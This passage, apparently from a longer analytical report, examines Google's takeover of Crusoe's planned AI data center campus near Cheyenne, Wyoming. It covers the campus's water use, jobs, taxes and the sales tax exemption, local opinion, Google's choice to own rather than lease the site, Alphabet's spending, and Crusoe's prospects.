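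Cooling the whole campus by evaporation would take about eight times as much water as the permits allow in total. The permits are therefore good evidence that the developers never planned to do so. The permanent well alone could supply enough water to remove about 6% of the heat, so evaporative cooling would still be possible on the hottest days.

Google's air-cooled system should lose almost no water, but its fans use electricity, and chillers may also have to run on hot days. If this raised the campus's electricity use by 5%, the increase would be about 630,000 megawatt-hours a year. At $100 per megawatt-hour, that would cost Google $63 million a year, and the plants would emit about 240,000 more tons of carbon dioxide annually before any capture. Cheyenne's cool climate should limit the increase.

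#### When will there be measurements?

The first annual reports of metered water use from the two main wells are due on 15 February 2027. Google will not have a working data center by then, so the reports can't settle the argument about cooling. They will mostly cover water used in construction, such as for mixing concrete and keeping down dust. If the first building opens in 2028, the report for that year will include its first fill, and the report for 2029 will be the first to cover a full year of normal use.

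Google has also promised to replenish the local watershed, as McCollum (2026) reported in September in *Google promises to replenish local watershed at open house in Cheyenne*. Keeping this promise should cost Google little if the campus uses as little water as planned. But companies usually replenish water by restoring streams and wetlands or reducing other people's use, and such projects would do little to refill a deep formation under the site.

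### Jobs and housing

Google expects up to 2,500 construction workers at the data center, half of Crusoe's estimate, and Tallgrass expects up to 2,740 at the power plant. If both peaks came at the same time, the two sites would have 5,240 workers, equal to about 5% of the county's population of roughly 100,000. Related Digital and Microsoft are also building in Cheyenne and will compete for some of the same workers and lodging.

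The number of permanent jobs is less certain. In January, Crusoe planned for about 400, from maintenance staff to engineers, according to Construction Owners' *Wyoming approves massive AI data center project*. In June, Cowboy State Daily put the number at more than 100 once service begins. The June figure may be lower because it covers only the first building. In Google's announcement, Walter promises "thousands of jobs", but most of those must be in construction.

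A similar Google project in Georgia suggests that the January figure is realistic. *Google confirms it will develop $17B data center near Augusta* (Hansen, 2026) reports that Google has promised 450 full-time jobs there for an investment of the same size. Even 450 jobs would be less than 1% of employment in Laramie County, and at $17 billion the campus would cost about $38 million per job.

The jobs could still be good ones for local graduates. Joe Schaffer, president of Laramie County Community College, says that data centers directly or indirectly employ more than 80 of its information technology alumni. They have also given the college more than $300,000 in scholarships, equipment and other support, according to Cheyenne LEADS's *Data Center Facts 06.11.26* (2026). Cheyenne LEADS promotes the industry, but the college is well placed to count its own graduates.

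Cheyenne's mayor, Patrick Collins, sees an advantage in the low number of long-term jobs, which he told SVI News, a Wyoming news site, does not burden the housing market. He is right about the finished data centers, but the thousands of people who build them do burden the housing market.

The developers do not plan to use "man camps", the temporary dormitories common in the oil and gas industry. Cowboy State Daily reports that workers will stay in rented homes, hotels, motels and recreational vehicles. This avoids a large camp near existing homes, but the workers will compete with residents for rentals. The developers committed $2.9 million to help Cheyenne build affordable housing. When Related Digital broke ground on its own campus, it promised $3.5 million to support 184 affordable units, or about $19,000 per unit. At that rate, $2.9 million would support about 150 units.

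Those 150 homes would be useful after the construction workers leave, but they would house only a small share of the more than 5,000 people at the peak. The commitment also dates from before Google's takeover became public, and it is unclear which company will pay for it.

### How much tax will Google pay?

Google has pledged "millions" in local taxes and grants for science and technology education, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Google pushes ahead with plans for $17 billion Wyoming data center*. The tax could be much more than that word suggests. Wyoming generally taxes commercial property on 9.5% of its market value. At a combined local and state rate of about 7% of that amount, each $1 billion of property would bring in:

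$1 billion × 0.095 × 0.07 = $6.7 million a year

If the whole $17 billion became taxable property at full value, Google would owe about $113 million a year. The actual bill should be lower because computers lose value quickly and assessors may value the buildings at less than they cost. Still, it could be several times what Microsoft pays. Microsoft's *Economic Impact CheyenneWY FY26Q4* (2026) puts the property tax revenue from its data centers at $11 million in 2025 and describes the company as the county's second-largest taxpayer. Tallgrass and AEP will also owe property tax on the power plant.

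Laramie County's government would keep only a small part of Google's property tax. A Wyoming county may levy at most 12 mills, or 1.2% of assessed value, for its general budget. That is about a sixth of the combined rate, while about 43 mills go to schools. The state guarantees each school district an amount set by a formula, counts local taxes toward it and takes back most of any surplus. Much of Google's school tax would therefore reduce what the state must spend on schools rather than increase local school budgets.

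The city of Cheyenne is in a weaker position than the county. The campus is outside the city, so Google would not owe city property tax unless Cheyenne annexed the site. But many workers will live in Cheyenne and use its roads and services.

Collins has argued that property taxes from data centers help make up for recent statewide property tax cuts. That revenue is especially useful while legislators are still discussing more cuts. But it would also make local budgets more dependent on one industry, whose equipment loses much of its taxable value within a few years unless the owners replace it.

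#### The sales tax exemption

Wyoming has exempted data center equipment from sales tax since 2010. Clark Stith, a Republican state representative from Rock Springs, tried to repeal the exemption in 2021. Many of his Republican colleagues opposed the repeal, as did Cheyenne-area officials and advocates for the energy, steel and technology industries.

The state does not know exactly what the exemption has cost. Many companies ignored its requests to report their savings, and those that replied reported more than $166 million, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Here's Why Wyoming Gives Tax Breaks To Huge Data Centers* (2026). Cheyenne LEADS's *Data Center Facts April 14 2026* (2026) estimates the lost revenue at $198 million between 2010 and 2024.

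The group says the exemption has brought nearly $7 billion to Wyoming. But that total consists of $3.7 billion of equipment and $3.2 billion of construction materials, much of which the companies probably bought from suppliers in other states. A better comparison is with what governments have received. The group's June figures are:

- **Tax on equipment and other personal property:** $48.1 million
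- **Permit and development fees:** $36.7 million
- **Sales tax on electricity, 2018–2024:** $27.0 million
- **Tax on land and buildings:** $10.4 million

These add up to $122 million, well below the estimated $198 million in lost sales tax. If the construction materials are taxed, the total could exceed that loss, because the tax would come to about $170 million at the same rate.

The exemption could save Google much more. The $198 million estimate is about 5.4% of the $3.7 billion that the companies spent on equipment. At that rate, Google would save about $535 million if it bought $10 billion of computers for Cheyenne. Those computers might produce about $200 million in property tax over five years.

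Sales tax on Google's electricity could make up much of the difference. Black Hills will sell Google power as a utility, and data centers in Cheyenne already pay sales tax on their electricity. At 5.4%, a power bill of $1.26 billion a year would produce about $68 million in annual tax. Any part of the price that Google pays directly to AEP might not be taxable in the same way, so the final contracts could affect public revenue as well as electricity bills.

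Whether the exemption is worthwhile depends on whether Google would have come without it. Gas, land and carbon dioxide storage were strong reasons to choose this site. But many other states offer similar exemptions, and a tax of several hundred million dollars could have made one of them more attractive.

### What do residents and officials think?

Google held an open house in Cheyenne in September and has discussed concerns with more than 200 residents, according to MATR. This gave residents more opportunity to raise concerns than the county's single hearing on the site plans in January, but by September the county had already approved the industrial zoning and the original site plans. The meetings could still affect how Google builds the campus and what it offers the community.

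Some residents distrust the companies as much as the technology. At the time of the January vote, a resident named Brant said, "It's scary when you think about the power and the water". Brant thought this was why the companies kept their plans secret, and asked what would happen to wastewater after repeated cooling cycles, Construction Owners reports. A closed system should produce little wastewater, although its operators may have to drain it for maintenance. Crusoe planned for the buildings to have their own wastewater treatment and septic systems.

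Water pollution from other projects has also affected trust. *As data centers flood Wyoming, water pollution fouls good faith* (Thuermer, 2026) reported on the problem in July, when developers were considering sites near Evanston and Wheatland. Neighbors can therefore worry about what a project might put into the ground even if it uses very little water.

Collins told a legislative committee on water in May that the city expected data center companies "to do no harm", according to WyoFile. He has welcomed each large project. When Crusoe and Tallgrass announced theirs, he predicted tax revenue and good jobs but gave no figures, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Cheyenne mayor welcomes 1.8 gigawatt data center* (2025). Drake (2026) argues in the opinion column *Data centers may be far from the savior* that Wyoming's need for steady revenue and jobs can lead it to accept short-term benefits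 that come with longer-term problems.

State policy is broadly favorable to data centers. Governor Mark Gordon's executive order "Data Centers the Wyoming Way" requires state agencies to coordinate their regulation of the industry. This could help them notice the combined effects of several projects on water, air and housing, but it could also just make approvals faster.

The companies' request to lease 1,700 acres of state land may get less public support, because the lease would end public access to it, as Bleizeffer reports. Rent from most state trust land in Wyoming supports public schools, so the state has to weigh that income against the loss of access.

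The community benefits are still small or undefined. After Google's announcement, Merzbach reported that people saw its promises on education and workers as "vague". As a rough comparison, Microsoft has invested $2.4 million in community projects around Cheyenne since 2018. Google could match that total with about 0.014% of its planned spending.

### The week of the announcement

Google announced the campus on 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections. Voters had just decided against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers, Reuters reported, citing the election website Ballotpedia. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for a statewide moratorium on new data centers, Ehsan writes.

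Data centers' 40 defeats in 41 ballot measures are a strong sign that they have trouble winning local votes. The results are an imprecise guide to national opinion, because measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. Google did not need a local vote for the Cheyenne campus, because the county commissioners had decided its zoning a year earlier.

The timing made Google's promises on power and water more important. Both address common objections to data centers, and other communities can now ask for the same terms. Wyoming, a Republican state where Donald Trump won more than 70% of the vote in 2024, is a relatively safe place for Google to make such promises. But in early December Google also confirmed the $17 billion campus in Georgia, where opponents of data center expansion had also won important races.

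## Why would Google own the site instead of renting it?

Google could have used the Wyoming campus without owning the data center. *Crusoe Pushed Aside at Wyoming AI Project After Google Concerns* (Torrence, Lim and colleagues, Bloomberg, 2026) reports that one idea under discussion was for a Google-backed neocloud to lease capacity there, which would have put less strain on Google's balance sheet. Google has not explained why it chose ownership. The most convincing reason is that it has committed to about 20 years of electricity for the site, and owning the buildings ensures it can use them for as long as it pays for the power.

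### Own, lease or rent

A hyperscaler can add computing capacity in three main ways. It can build and own a data center, lease a building from a developer and fill it with its own computers, or rent computing from a neocloud that supplies the space and the machines. The table shows who usually carries the main costs and risks, although contracts vary.

| | Build and own | Lease a building | Rent computing |
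|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the building | Hyperscaler | Developer and its lenders | Neocloud or its landlord |
| Cost of the computers | Hyperscaler | Usually the hyperscaler | Neocloud |
| Construction overruns | Hyperscaler | Mainly the developer | Mainly the neocloud or its landlord |
| Late opening | Hyperscaler | Developer loses rent, hyperscaler loses time | Neocloud loses revenue, hyperscaler loses time |
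| Outdated chips | Hyperscaler | Usually the hyperscaler | Hyperscaler until the contract ends, then the neocloud |
| Falling demand | Hyperscaler has an empty building | Hyperscaler pays rent until the lease ends | Hyperscaler pays until the contract ends |

Crusoe's first campus in Abilene, for example, is leased. Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl put in $5 billion and JPMorgan lent $9.6 billion against a 15-year lease, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. Oracle supplied the Nvidia computers. Once a building like this earns rent, the developer can sell it to a long-term investor and put the money into the next one. An adviser to Crusoe called this recycling capital when Crusoe (2024) announced the Abilene financing.

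A hyperscaler that leases a data center but brings its own computers still has to buy them, and they often cost more than the building, which limits how much leasing saves. Microsoft said roughly three-quarters of its $45.2 billion in capital spending between July and September 2026 went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

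Renting computing also avoids that purchase, and it can be faster. Microsoft turned to neoclouds in 2025 because they had already secured power and chips, The American Bazaar reported. Its commitments to them had reached $33 billion, including a $19.4 billion agreement with Nebius for about 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with 'neoclouds' like Nebius, CoreWeave* (Tom's Hardware). That is roughly $194,000 per chip over the life of the contract.

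A renter can also leave old chips behind. Microsoft is winding down its use of Oracle's AI cloud after the two companies did not renew a deal, EconoTimes reports, citing Bloomberg. Oracle's servers there contain an older generation of Nvidia chips, according to 新浪网's *微软重估AI算力租赁策略，退出多项高风险数据中心项目* (2026). Oracle now has to find another use for them, as Microsoft would have had to do if it had bought the same chips.

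A customer that rents can still face delays. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said late deliveries by neoclouds had held down Microsoft's spending, and the company cut its capital forecast for the year by $5 billion, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). The delays let Microsoft keep the money for longer but left it with less computing to use or sell.

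### Google's possible reasons

#### Cost and schedule

Google's reported concerns about Crusoe's costs and timetable are the best evidence that Google wanted more control, though the reports come from unnamed sources. As owner, Google could redesign the buildings, choose the contractors and decide which building to finish first. It has already used that control to drop one of Crusoe's five buildings.

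Reliability may have been another concern. Winter weather affected cooling equipment at Abilene and took buildings offline for days, and Crusoe had trouble running gas generators there, according to people who spoke to Torrence and colleagues. Both problems would worry a customer planning a gas-powered campus in Wyoming. But Oracle, the tenant at Abilene, told Bloomberg that Crusoe was "a strong and reliable partner". No source directly connects the outages to Google's decision.

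#### Dealing with the utility

Google's direct negotiations with Black Hills are well documented, but they only weakly explain why it would own the site, because a tenant can also sign its own electricity contract.

The length of the power contracts is a better reason. If Google had taken a 15-year lease like the one in Abilene, starting in 2028, it would have expired in 2043, five years before the supply agreements with Black Hills. Google would then have had to renew on the landlord's terms or risk paying for power at a site it no longer controlled. It could have asked for a longer lease, but owning the buildings largely solves the problem, provided that any lease on the land lasts as long as the power contracts. This is an inference from the dates, and Google has not given it as a reason.

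#### Cheaper finance

Alphabet can almost certainly borrow more cheaply than Crusoe, and a landlord's financing costs end up in the rent. Borrowing $17 billion at a rate three percentage points higher than Alphabet's would have cost Crusoe an extra $510 million a year. Neither company has published financing terms for Wyoming, so this is only an illustration.

The 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, took $14.6 billion of debt and equity, or about $12 billion per gigawatt. At the same rate, 1.8 GW in Wyoming would have cost about $22 billion, of which Crusoe and its partners might have had to put up $7.5 billion. Investors valued Crusoe at $10 billion in 2025. It could have brought in partners, as it did in Texas, but the project would still have been hard to finance.

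Borrowing costs might favor owning the site, but Alphabet was already spending so much that it had a reason to let someone else pay for the buildings. Using a neocloud was reportedly a way to limit the strain on Google's balance sheet.

#### A site with approvals

According to the public record, Google took over a site with industrial zoning and a power plant already under way. Starting again elsewhere could have delayed Google by years, but it would have had the same head start as a tenant. The head start therefore better explains why Google stayed in Cheyenne than why it wanted to own the data center.

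### Can Alphabet afford it?

Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion between July and September 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier. At that rate, $17 billion is about a month's spending.

| Year | Capital spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $52.5 billion | Actual |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | Actual |
| 2026 | $195–205 billion | Company guidance |
| 2027 | "A significant increase" | Company guidance reported by measuredai |
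| 2027 | $300 billion | Expectation reported by Fortune |

The $300 billion figure comes from *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Gerut does not clearly attribute it to the company, and Alphabet's chief financial officer promised more details the following quarter, so it is safer to treat it as an outside estimate. Even to meet the 2026 guidance, Alphabet's spending has to jump again, to between $63 billion and $73 billion in the last three months of the year, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

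Google has not published a yearly budget for Wyoming, so the table spreads the $17 billion evenly across the years and compares each year's share with the midpoint of the 2026 guidance and the $300 billion estimate for 2027.

| Spending period | Per year | Share of $200 billion | Share of $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $5.7 billion | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 5 years | $3.4 billion | 1.7% | 1.1% |

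These shares are probably too low for the finished campus, because the $17 billion may exclude most of the computers. If the full cost were closer to the $40 billion that Crusoe planned, Google would spend $8 billion a year over five years, still only 4% of its 2026 budget.

Alphabet can afford the Wyoming site, but it is buying many campuses at once, and its business no longer generates enough cash to cover them all. In the third quarter, its capital spending was 121% of its cash from operations. Rijo reports that the company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares that quarter. In June, it had announced that it was raising $84.8 billion in equity for AI infrastructure.

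Investors have begun to object to Alphabet's spending. Its shares fell in July when it raised its spending forecast, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). They fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on 28 October, although slower search growth also disappointed investors that day. The analyst Luke Lango told clients that Alphabet was now funding its expansion "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash".

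Leasing might not have solved this problem, because a long lease also commits Google to future payments. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing for the quarter lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that extend past 2031. That is more than five times its planned capital spending for 2026.

### Are hyperscalers pushing developers aside?

Events in the week of the Wyoming sale gave this idea some support. Microsoft declined to expand an agreement with Nscale in Texas, and Bloomberg reported that it planned tighter oversight of some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale, according to Reuters. The expansion would have more than doubled Microsoft's lease and could have brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026). EconoTimes' *IREN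 and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) reports that Microsoft is also dropping some developments it considers risky.

Microsoft's review is not a full retreat from neoclouds. CNBC's sources said Microsoft had not decided which providers to stop using, and a company spokesperson said it relied on its own data centers, leased facilities and outside partners. Developers were also not solely to blame for the delays. EconoTimes reports that IREN partly blamed its delays on a customer's design change. IREN did not name the customer, but CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked IREN to upgrade networking equipment. Microsoft seems to be choosing its suppliers more carefully, which is bad for weak neoclouds but could help reliable ones.

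Google's purchase of Intersect Power is stronger evidence that it wants to do more of the work itself. Intersect develops data centers alongside dedicated renewable and gas-fired power plants. Google was already its partner before buying it in a deal that closed on 10 March 2026 and valued it at $5.9 billion, measuredai reports. In November 2025, Amanda Peterson Corio described the wider aim as turning Google "from a power customer to an infrastructure partner".

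When Google bought the energy developer Intersect, it gained people who know how to find land and power, the work that Crusoe did in Wyoming. This may have made Google more willing to take over the Cheyenne site, although no source mentions Intersect in connection with it. Google still does not own the generators everywhere, since it left the power plants in Cheyenne to Tallgrass and AEP.

#### The campus in Armstrong County

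The Goodnight campus in Armstrong County, Texas, is the best evidence that Google still wants Crusoe's help. Google confirmed the partnership to Cleanview. According to Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus*, construction began in May 2025, six months before Google announced its plans for the county. Satellite images from February 2026 showed two completed buildings and four under construction. The first phase is due to be finished in 2027.

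Crusoe's early plan, made before Google's role became public, called for 1,030 MW and $29 billion of investment, according to New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix*. The first phase could have four buildings drawing up to 530 MW, according to a county tax agreement described in The Energy Mag's *Crusoe Plans $1B Texas AI Data Center Expansion, Pursues Nuclear Power* (2026).

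But Crusoe is not Google's landlord there. New Project Media reported soon after Google's November 2025 announcement that Crusoe had agreed to sell the project. Google then took control of the main site through a synthetic lease led by Bank of America, according to *Google’s Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026). In a synthetic lease, lenders usually hold legal title to the property, while the company that uses it controls it and takes on most of an owner's risks.

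In both states, Crusoe found and prepared a site and Google took control of it. Crusoe stayed on to build in Texas, where construction was well under way and replacing the developer would have been disruptive. In Wyoming, there were no buildings to finish. Google's move toward ownership in Texas also came more than six months before the reported dispute in Wyoming, so it probably wanted to control its largest campuses in general. Its concerns about Crusoe may have affected who would build the Cheyenne campus more than who would own it.

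Hyperscalers still need developers, but the Google cases suggest that the strongest customers can own the long-term asset themselves and pay developers for particular jobs.

### Crusoe's business after the sale

In Wyoming, Crusoe applied to build and lease a campus but ended up preparing the site for a buyer. A company that prepares a site gets paid only once, but it needs relatively little capital, and the buyer takes on the risk of building and operating the data center. Building and leasing a campus requires raising billions of dollars, but the company can collect rent for 15 years and may still own a valuable building afterward.

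How well Crusoe did from the sale depends mainly on the undisclosed price. If Google only reimbursed Crusoe's costs, Crusoe spent more than a year on a flagship project for little profit. If Google paid a large premium, Crusoe made money without borrowing for construction. Either way, it lost the larger, steadier income it might have earned from the finished campus.

Crusoe still has more than 6 GW under contract elsewhere. In July, Crusoe (2026) announced a 1 GW campus in Childress, Texas, for an unnamed hyperscaler. Crusoe's partner Lancium owns the land and will develop the energy infrastructure, so Crusoe's role is almost the reverse of its role in Wyoming.

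Crusoe still plans to lease out other data centers. *West Texas is getting another huge data center campus* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Crusoe filed plans in the autumn for two more in West Texas, worth $4.8 billion, and that Meta might lease them. In October, Crusoe also announced a $700 million financing facility for power equipment with the investment firm Neuberger. Some lenders still trust it, then, although The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reports that investors are worried about how much debt neoclouds are taking on.

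Crusoe's profit is hard to estimate from the 6 GW figure, because a gigawatt that Crusoe builds for a fee is worth much less to it than one it owns and leases. If Crusoe lists its shares, investors will want to know how much of the total it builds for a fee and how much it owns.

### How many announced projects will be canceled?

Carson Kearl, the Enverus analyst, forecasts that developers will cancel as much as 80% to 85% of planned projects. He bases this mainly on the supply of chips between now and about 2030. If there are enough chips for only a fraction of the announced buildings, the rest would have no use. Kearl also told Cowboy State Daily that when developers like Crusoe don't name a tenant, he assumes they don't have one.

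The Wyoming project gives mixed evidence for that assumption. Crusoe had no signed tenant, so Kearl would have been right about the contract, but a serious customer was interested and the project survived. An undisclosed tenant can be a signed customer with a confidentiality agreement, a customer the developer only hopes to find, or something in between.

The forecast is also only one analyst's estimate, given in a newspaper interview without a published method. Kearl tracks projects at many stages of discussion, and a developer may propose several sites while intending to build only one, so canceling the others would hardly indicate a collapse. Chip supply could also grow faster than he expects, but shortages of power equipment or local opposition could still stop projects.

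As a rough illustration, if the same rate applied to Crusoe's 40 GW pipeline, 6 to 8 GW would survive. That is little more than the company already has under contract, so most of the growth the pipeline implies would not happen.

Google's Wyoming campus has a much better chance than the average project. It has a committed user and power contracts, its equipment is on order, and Google designs many of its own chips. But Google relies on other companies to manufacture those chips, so a severe chip shortage could still leave part of the campus empty.
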